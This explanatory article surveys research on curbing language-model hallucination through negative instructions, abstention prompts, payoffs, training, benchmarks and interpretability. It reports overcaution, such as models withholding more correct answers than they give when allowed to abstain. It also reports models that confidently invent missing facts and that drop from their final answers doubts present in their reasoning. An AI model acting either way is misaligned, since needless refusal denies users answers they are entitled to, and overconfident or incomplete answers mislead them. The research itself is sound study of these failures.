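That experiment tested whether a model notices a reversed task. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to forbidding a word. They told chatbots to avoid one topic, the "pink elephant", and discuss a related one instead, such as British universities instead of American ones. Many of the test conversations led naturally to the forbidden topic. The table gives the share of replies that mentioned it.

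| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before this training, the instruction didn't help the OpenHermes models avoid the forbidden topic. Castricato and colleagues then trained them to prefer a revised reply that left the topic out over the original reply that mentioned it. The forbidden topic varied between conversations, so the models had to learn to follow the instruction rather than to avoid particular topics. After training, they avoided a topic about as well as GPT-4 when told to, and without the instruction they still mentioned it as often as before.

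This is very close to the training that Goldberg proposed for "don't hallucinate", and it shows that a model can learn to connect a negative instruction with the intended behaviour. It also explains why results from one model are a poor guide to another, since two models given the same instruction may differ only in whether they were trained to follow it.

Many newer models do better. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, to write short texts under one to twelve rules at a time, and checked the results with programs. On average, the models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 87% of the time when there were at least eight rules. These rates aren't directly comparable with Rana's, because the semantic pressure is probably low when a model can usually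 write a short essay without any given word.

The party game Taboo is a harder test, because its cards forbid the words a player would most naturally use. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models describe the words on 194 Italian cards. The share of gemma-3-4b's descriptions that followed the rules rose from 34% when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words to 91% when it listed and banned them. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning off, the share rose from 25% to 72%, and with reasoning on it reached 97% under the ban. A model of four billion parameters can therefore obey a ban on obvious words most of the time, at least when it can describe the same thing in other ways.

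However, people who read descriptions written under the instruction guessed the word only 23% of the time, compared with 38% when software blocked the forbidden words directly. Candussio and colleagues think the instruction made the models overcautious, so their descriptions contained too little information. The comparison is small, with eight people and 80 cards, but it suggests that counting violations alone can make a negative instruction look better than it is.

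### Positive and negative wording

Negative instructions are common in deployed software. About 31% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection taken from program code, contain at least one negative instruction. Developers often use these instructions to counter a model's known tendencies, such as verbosity and hallucination.

Like Google's prompting guide, *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) advises against vague prohibitions. It recommends positive wording, such as "Use only the provided sources", over "Do not hallucinate", and reserves negative wording for hard boundaries, such as "do not invent citations". But the citation instruction has the same weakness as "Do not hallucinate", because a model writing from memory would have to know which of its citations are real.

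The evidence for positive wording is mostly indirect. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of the requirements that matched their usual way of writing code, but were 9.3 percentage points worse on requirements that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because the negative version requires the model to suppress its default. It didn't test the same requirement in both wordings, so the difference may come from how unusual the requirement was.

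The instruction in the pink-elephant experiment named a topic to discuss instead of the forbidden one, and the untrained OpenHermes models still mentioned the forbidden topic as often as before. Offering a positive alternative is sensible, but it may do little for a model that hasn't learned to follow this kind of instruction.

### From a forbidden word to a false statement

Even if newer models can avoid a word on request, they may not be able to avoid falsehoods on request. A ban on a word specifies exactly what to suppress, but "Do not hallucinate" doesn't identify any statement, so the model first has to work out which of the things it might write are false. It can't do this from the words alone. For example, "3 July" was a false answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it is the right answer for many other people.

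Suppression is also less useful when most of the alternatives are wrong. If a model doesn't know a stranger's birthday, forbidding one wrong date would be easy, but the model would then choose among the other 364, of which 363 are wrong. A model can obey a ban on "bush" by using any other word, but it can obey a ban on false birthdays only by giving the right date or admitting ignorance. The instruction mentions neither of those answers, and it works only if it makes one of them more likely.

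A popular myth presents a different difficulty, because the false answer may be the one the model is most likely to give. In Rana's terms, the semantic pressure is high. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the forbidden word 44% of the time under such pressure, even though the prompt named it. With a myth, the model would have to avoid a similarly likely answer without being told which answer to avoid.

A ban on a letter is a useful intermediate case because the model must also work out which words to avoid. In Vasileva's tests, models followed such a ban only 47% of the time when it was the only rule, compared with 98% for a forbidden word. This is partly because a letter occurs in many words and models read tokens instead of letters. The better models failed far less often. Across all the tests of this rule, GPT-5.5 accounted for 58 of the 5,267 failures and Llama 3.1 405B for 511. So a model can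 follow a ban that doesn't list the forbidden words, provided it can recognise them. Unlike a word containing a "k", which can be identified from its spelling, a false birthday claim can't be identified from its wording alone.

The same difference affects training. Castricato and colleagues could build their examples automatically because software can detect whether a reply mentions a topic. To build similar examples for "do not hallucinate", a developer needs questions with known answers. When the trained model gets a new question, it has no known answer to check its reply against, so it would need the internal signal that Goldberg's first condition requires. The experiments with forbidden words and topics support only his second condition, that a model can learn to act on the instruction.

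## Letting a model say "I don't know" and penalising wrong answers

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure is more useful than telling it "do not hallucinate", because it gives the model something to do instead. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this permission to abstain on PopQA, a set of factual questions that leans towards obscure subjects. It compared the permission with other ways of getting a model to hold back, and shows how many correct answers are lost with each.

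### What GPT-5 mini withheld

The plain prompt only asked for an answer, while the permission prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when it was uncertain. Under confidence thresholding, the model gave a confidence score with every answer, and a program returned only the answers with the highest scores.

The I-CALM prompt also asked for a confidence figure. It stated payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and listed five norms, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The payoffs appeared only in the prompt and were not used for training.

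Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess in a second stage. The guess showed whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer. Without this stage, it would be hard to tell a model that abstains when its answer is likely to be wrong from one that just abstains often.

When allowed to abstain, GPT-5 mini had a coverage of 0.290 and a false-answer rate of 0.220. Per 100 questions, it gave 29 answers, about 23 right and 6 wrong. Those 23 were 46.8% of all its right answers once forced guesses were included. The total was therefore about 48, of which the model had withheld about 26 by abstaining. The table repeats this calculation for each method.

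| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
| Permission to abstain | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| Confidence thresholding | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |

A sentence in the prompt can sharply reduce false answers, but when allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld more right answers than it gave. The I-CALM prompt lost far fewer right answers than plain permission did, but produced about 14 more wrong ones. The two prompts score the same if a wrong answer is penalised as much as a right one is rewarded, and plain permission scores better if wrong answers are penalised more.

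Confidence thresholding did slightly better than I-CALM for this model, with a false-answer rate of 0.323 against 0.355 at the same coverage of 0.564. Thresholding needs a program outside the model and someone to choose the cut-off, whereas I-CALM needs only a prompt. Among the answers given, I-CALM also had a smaller average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, at about 15 percentage points compared with 20 under thresholding.

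The permission had very different effects on the other two models. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2% of questions, too few to be useful. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70%, and per 100 questions it gave 48 right answers and 23 wrong ones, the same as under I-CALM after rounding. A developer who tested the sentence on one of the three models would have learned almost nothing about its effect on the other two.

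With I-CALM, Llama no longer refused every question, but about half of its answers were wrong. It answered 45 of every 100 questions and got 23 of those wrong, compared with 66 wrong answers per 100 questions under the plain prompt.

Zong and colleagues summarise their results with a score for how well a model's abstentions match its errors. The score is the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers given, minus 1, so random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. They report that I-CALM improved this score by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at equal coverage. The score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

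The score also depends on forced guesses that no user would see. Gemini scored 0.31 with the permission prompt and 0.38 with I-CALM, although the answers it gave were almost equally good. The difference came from the forced guesses. About 31% of them were right after the permission prompt and 22% after I-CALM, which made I-CALM's abstentions look better chosen.

### What the payoffs ask for

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. With I-CALM's payoffs, giving it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and abstaining earns 0.4. Answering pays only if

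2p − 1 > 0.4, and so p > 0.7

A model that maximised its expected payoff would answer only when it was more than 70% confident. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. Subtracting 0.4 from all three payoffs gives +0.6 for a correct answer, −1.4 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If these are then scaled so that a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, which matches their formula for a 70% threshold.

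Some benchmarks now reward abstention too. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model describes a person or thing and earns a point for each of three requested facts that it gets right. An abstention earns one point, and a wrong fact loses nothing. A model therefore gains by answering if it expects to get more than one fact right, which is a fairly low threshold.

GPT-5 mini did not keep to the 70% threshold. If it had answered only when it had a better than 70% chance of being right, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 35.5% were. Per 100 questions, it gave 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstained on 44, which comes to about 34 points under the I-CALM prompt's scoring. Saying "I don't know" to every question would have scored 40. The model's responses to the permission prompt, which didn't mention scoring, would have scored about 45.

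A model could miss the threshold because it overestimates its chance of being right or because it doesn't apply the rule. Zong and colleagues partly separated these causes by announcing extreme payoffs to GPT-5 mini. The false-answer rates below are theirs, and the coverage figures are calculated from their other published rates. The first row matches their results for the prompt without the norms.

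| Payoffs for right, wrong and abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never worth answering | 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer a hundredfold should have made GPT-5 mini abstain on nearly every question, but it had no visible effect. Raising the reward for abstaining did reduce the share of questions the model answered, but it still answered 43% of them when even a correct answer would have earned 39 points less than "I don't know". The model evidently wasn't calculating expected payoffs. The numbers acted more like a hint that abstaining was welcome, so a developer can't use them to set a precise error rate.

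### What the norms added

Zong and colleagues removed one part of the I-CALM prompt at a time to find out what each contributed. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25% and got 26% of those wrong, so asking for confidence made the model more willing to answer.

Removing the norms comes close to the missing experiment on "do not hallucinate", because it compares the same prompt with and without general advice about honesty. Adding the norms cut coverage from 68% to 56%, with about 3 fewer right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. General advice can therefore change what a model does, at least when the prompt also allows the model to abstain. The study tested the norms separately and found that no single one accounted for the whole effect, but it didn't test five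 irrelevant sentences in the same place as a control.

All the prompt versions tried on GPT-5 mini fall near one curve, on which more abstention goes with fewer false answers, and a simple confidence threshold did as well at the same coverage. Nothing here suggests that the norms made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemini and Llama, the norms mattered more than the payoffs. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, abstentions matched errors best under the full prompt.

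### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question in PopQA has an answer, so a model that abstains has a gap in its own knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that no one can answer well, mixing more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets with answerable ones.

Some of the questions have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Some are ambiguous or concern events too recent for the model's training data. Others, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, contain a false premise. The rest leave out a necessary fact, as when a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A model can detect that the weight is missing from the question alone.

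Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it admitted uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out a false premise. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. The best on average, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-4o on 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. On most datasets, models rarely abstained without a reason. An LLM judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

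Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining when they should. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, but a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 46%. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 71% to 43% after similar training. The average drop was 24 percentage points. The same training raised accuracy on answerable questions by 3 and 5 points.

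The decline also appeared in mathematics, which reasoning models train on heavily. Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary word problems and deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final answer. When the researchers allowed one of these models to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often.

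They suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to sound definite, but there is little direct evidence for this. They also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The stage with such rewards lowered its average score only from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, close to the best ordinary models. Giskard later found that reasoning models were better at debunking claims that users stated directly, which is another reason not to assume that the decline is general.

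Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, with no significant increase in needless abstentions. They doubt that the prompt gives models any deeper ability to reason about uncertainty. That may not matter much to a developer, because the prompt describes problems the model can find in the question itself, such as a missing dose or a false premise.

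### An instruction compared with an outside gate

Many companies want a model to answer only from documents they supply. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, wrote 50 test questions for this setting. Ten had an answer in the supplied text. The model should have abstained on the other 40, because the text was missing, contradictory or irrelevant, or because the prompt demanded a confident answer that the text couldn't support.

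Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to 15 of the 50 questions and GPT-4o-mini to 19. When the system prompt told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, neither gave any unsupported answers, but each refused one of the ten questions it could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the three, went from 25 unsupported or wrong answers to 3.

These samples are very small. One needless refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%, and no unsupported answers in 40 with a true rate of up to about 9%.

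Hintsanen also tried a gate, a program that blocks weakly supported answers without relying on the model to follow an instruction. It computes a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three repeated answers that agree, P is the similarity between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

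The gate let through every answer to the ten answerable questions, so it avoided the needless refusals. It failed when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to repeat the answer from one source, and the gate let 7 of 10 such answers through. The lowest values found for these answers, A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, give a deficit of 1 − 1.39/3, or about 0.54, which is just under the limit.

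Hintsanen recommends combining the instruction with the gate, so that either the model or the gate can stop an answer. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combination gave the same totals as the instruction alone, including the needless refusal. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it prevented one more error.

The gate made a larger difference in a second test, which gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 of them when instructed to and on all 100 with the gate. But Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, and the gate is much stricter without supporting text because C is always 0. The test shows that a gate can stop a model that follows instructions poorly from answering, but not how many false answers this prevented.

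### Training a model to abstain

GPT-3.5-turbo's 38 answers fit the pattern of the forbidden-topic experiment, in which some models ignored a negative instruction until they had trained on it. Developers can similarly train a model to abstain, by giving it examples of abstention or rewarding it for abstaining.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel used examples to teach models to admit what they don't know. Their dataset, HypoTermInstruct, pairs real terms with 676 invented ones, which they checked against three search engines and a large collection of web text. A good answer explains the real term and admits that the other doesn't seem to exist. They fine-tuned 400 pairs of models on about 69,000 examples each. The only difference within each pair was that one model had 13% of its general examples replaced with questions from HypoTermInstruct.

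The test used invented terms that the models hadn't seen in training. Gemma3-4B improved by about 25 percentage points and Llama3.1-8B by about 1 point or less. The side effects were small. General knowledge scores fell by about 0.3 points, and explicit refusals to explain real terms rose by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a safety test fell by about 2 points in the versions without earlier instruction training.

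The gain carried over only weakly to ordinary facts. All the models improved by less than one point on FactScore, which checks the individual claims in a longer text. The models seem to have learned mainly to react to unfamiliar, invented terms, and questions about real people or things usually contain no such warning sign. To tie the behaviour to an instruction such as "say so if you don't know", a developer would still need the kind of preference training that Goldberg proposed.

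Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn a higher reward, can make I-CALM's imaginary payoffs real. One such method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering should earn more on average than abstaining when the model is more than 50% confident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained models with different abstention rewards and found that coverage barely changed, although a higher reward for abstention should in principle make a model more cautious. Real payoffs, like announced ones, therefore gave poor control over how often a model answers.

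Zhang and colleagues also asked whether models trained this way are better at choosing when to abstain. A fair comparison has to hold coverage, the share of questions a model answers, fixed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions, while one that answers 80% and gets 90% right hallucinates on 8%. The second might be just as reliable if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

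At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce the false-answer rate by correcting answers or by withholding the wrong ones:

false-answer rate = (errors before − net corrections − errors withheld) / questions answered

The hypothetical model that withheld 25 of its 40 errors and answered 70 questions got 15 of those answers wrong, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrected 7 of those 15 errors, the rate would drop to 8/70, or 11%, even though the model was no better at choosing when to abstain.

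Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models and three sets of questions. The original model would have got 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. Having the original model abstain below a confidence threshold did about as well, at 85%, when confidence was measured by how much its repeated answers varied in meaning. The figure was only 59% when confidence was measured by the model's raw probabilities. TruthRL's advantage over the better threshold came from giving more correct answers.

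The paper's method, TAPS, therefore separates learning to answer from deciding when to abstain. It first trains the model only to answer correctly, giving a reward of −1 for anything else, including an abstention. It then withholds answers that fall below a threshold on a separate confidence measure, and the developer can change that threshold at any time. At equal coverage, its average false-answer rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least that many about one time in eight, so it is safer to conclude that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL and easier to adjust. TAPS beat two other abstention-training methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points.

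The training stage of TAPS uses the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. This does no harm as long as the filter stays in place, but anyone who used the trained model without the filter would see all the guesses. The method also depends heavily on the confidence measure. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so Zhang and colleagues had to refit their measure to the trained model.

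### How often models abstained in 2026

The technical report *Jais 3* (2026) introduces a family of Arabic-centred models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras and Inception. It also tests what other recent models do when they can't answer, including on AA-Omniscience, which covers facts from 42 topics and allows abstention. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from each model's accuracy and how often it abstained when it didn't give the right answer.

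| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5 | 27.8 | 1.7 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.2 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 41% |
| Jais 3 375B | 20.5 | 13.8 | 65.7 | 40% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 76.0 | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave about 6 fewer right answers but made 11 fewer errors, so it scores higher if each error subtracts a point. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained more often than either and still made the most errors, because there were many more questions it could not answer correctly.

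The Jais developers emphasise that their models usually admit it when they can't answer. The largest one did so 83% of the time in this test. But it answered only a third of the questions, which is the main reason for its low error count, and 40% of those answers were wrong. An answer from GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely to be right, even though that model nearly always guesses when it doesn't know.

The pattern is more extreme on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions. The largest Jais model abstained on 94% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 5, under 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The report also gives an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions answered. If the report uses the standard SimpleQA formula, Jais got about 3 questions in 100 right and 6 wrong,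 and abstained on the other 91, while GPT-5.6 Sol got about 72 right and 28 wrong.

Gemini abstained on none of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in this test, but on 54% of such questions in AA-Omniscience. The questions differ, and the instructions may too, but a gap this large makes it risky to call a model cautious or reckless based on a single benchmark. These are also one developer's tests, and they include its own models.

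A third test, HalluScore, has 621 questions in Arabic, 266 of them with a false or unanswerable premise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 86%, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 71% for the largest Jais model. The other questions test ordinary knowledge, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, the two models that were least likely to say "I don't know" on SimpleQA-Verified scored highest on a test where many questions should be rejected.

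Language also affected how often the more cautious models abstained. On an Arabic translation of SimpleQA-Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 41% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 63% in English. For the largest Jais model, which its developers built for Arabic speakers, the rate was 77% in Arabic and 94% in English.

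## Whether a model can tell that it knows an answer

Permission to abstain and a confidence threshold both work better if something inside the model tracks whether it knows the answer. The model's internal activity might differ when it recalls a fact and when it invents one. The model might be able to report that difference when asked, and the difference might influence whether it answers or abstains. None of these three claims guarantees the others. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, its internal activity may well have differed from when it gave a birthday it knew. If so, the difference didn't stop it from answering, and the model may or may not have been able to report it.

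### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study by Anthropic researchers, measured self-knowledge in two ways in four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It mostly used pretrained models with no further training.

P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a proposed answer is right. To measure it, the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They took the probability that the model gave to "(A)" as P(True).

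When the prompt included 20 solved examples, the largest model's P(True) values were reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at judging a smaller model's answers than a larger model's.

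The results also depended on the question format. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but its accuracy and calibration dropped sharply when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. It chose that option too rarely, even after seeing examples. Recognising that none of the answers is right, which is closer to what abstention requires, is evidently harder for a model than choosing the best of several.

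Further training can distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained on human feedback and found them badly calibrated, but dividing the models' logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. This division does the opposite of the sharpening Goldberg described. With two options, it lowers a confidence of 99% to about 86%.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. To train a predictor of P(IK), the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question.

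These labels measure how often the model is right, regardless of how it reached the answer. If a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 picked a number at random, it would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75.

After training on trivia, the predictor was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how well it separated questions the largest model could answer from those the model couldn't, on trivia and on other tasks. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random question the model could answer gets a higher P(IK) than a random question it couldn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

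| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so the predictor had not been trained on the maths problems in either column. Some of what the predictor learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but it was much less useful on three of the other four.

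The trivia-only predictor's calibration worsened even more. On the missing-word task, it gave almost every question a low P(IK). Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.431, while always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. On the maths problems, it was mostly underconfident, while the predictor trained on four tasks was overconfident. Confidence scores that are well calibrated on one kind of question may therefore need recalibrating for another.

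P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that were about equally capable but had different training text. Each predictor was somewhat better at predicting its own model's results than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of P(IK), but not all. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a source that answered the question, although the predictor had trained only on questions without sources.

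Because P(IK) comes from an extra output, it is evidence that the model has a signal of whether it knows an answer, but not that it can report that signal. The researchers also tried training the model to state its confidence in words as a percentage, hoping this would carry over better to new tasks, but they dropped the approach after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

### What newer models say they know

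Newer models can say whether they know an answer when asked directly, though not very reliably. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked trivia questions of three commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it knew the answer. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

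| Model | Said yes, right | Said yes, wrong | Said no, right | Said no, wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 81.2 | 11.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 3.2 | 0.95 |

Gemini's self-reports matched its results on 91% of the questions, the highest share of the three. But a model that gets 93% of questions right can match 93% of the time by always saying yes. The last column, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), corrects for this. It compares how often the model said yes to questions it got right with how often it said yes to questions it got wrong, with both rates converted to positions on a normal curve:

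d′ = Φ⁻¹(yes rate when right) − Φ⁻¹(yes rate when wrong)

Gemini said yes to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68. A d′ of 0 means the self-reports carry no information, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is nearly perfect.

These self-reports contain some information, but they would make a poor filter. If a program had withheld an answer whenever Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that it didn't know, it would have withheld about 15 right answers to prevent 3 wrong ones. For GPT 5.2, it would have withheld roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but still let through 11 wrong ones.

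### Reading the signal with a probe

A researcher doesn't have to rely on the model's own report. A probe, the kind of small classifier that Goldberg cited, reads the model's internal activity directly. To build a probe for falsehood, a researcher runs the model on many statements labelled true or false and records the activity at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h. The researcher then fits a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

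probability of falsehood = σ(w·h + b)

is high for the false statements and low for the true ones, where σ is the logistic function. The test is whether the probe also works on statements it has not seen. A probe for unanswerability works the same way, with answerable and unanswerable questions as the labelled examples.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite several studies in which probes found signs of unanswerability, in some cases before the model had written anything. They also tested two published detectors that read a model's internal activity, using ten models and three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Averaged over the models, HaMI reached an AUROC of 0.84 and HaloScope 0.71. Both scores are well above chance (0.5), which is good evidence that a signal exists, and the gap between them is good evidence that its usefulness depends on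 the detector.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe learned from labels that the model doesn't have. The probe might also respond to something that merely accompanies falsehood or ignorance, such as a rare name in the question. That would matter little to a developer who only wants to catch errors, as long as the probe works on new questions. But it would weaken the claim that the model can tell what it knows, because an outsider could notice a rare name too.

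### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer can show whether the signal influences its behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a partial copy of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, then tested the results by changing those features in the original model.

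In one example, the model didn't know the name Michael Batkin. When it continued a sentence about which sport he plays, it wrote that he plays pickleball. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him.

The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

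The researchers then activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin. The model stopped abstaining and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism responds to whether the model recognises a name, not whether it knows the fact the user wants. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

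The model also declined when the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name it didn't recognise. A moderately famous name can therefore be riskier than an obscure one. The warning about very obscure subjects in Claude's 2024 system prompts would apply to the question about Batson, which this model already declined to answer, but not to the one about Karpathy. The separate warning about citations, which only some of those prompts included, would apply to both.

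Other evidence suggests the mechanism isn't unique to Claude. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and showed that changing these features affected the model's behaviour. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a follow-up in which the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic. Steering the entity features still worked on that wrong fact, which again suggests they track recognition rather than correctness.

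The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan wasn't enough to make the model refuse, and the other interventions needed much stronger changes than occur naturally. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes.

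### Why a model answers when it has signs that it shouldn't

Nguyen and colleagues more systematically studied the choice between answering and abstaining. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi. The models were given three sets of questions, each containing both answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in the first set had no definite answer, those in the second asked about passages that didn't contain the answer, and those in the third required several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

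They measured the choice just before the model wrote its first token. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and all others count as starting an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens minus the highest among the abstaining tokens:

Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as likely as its best abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

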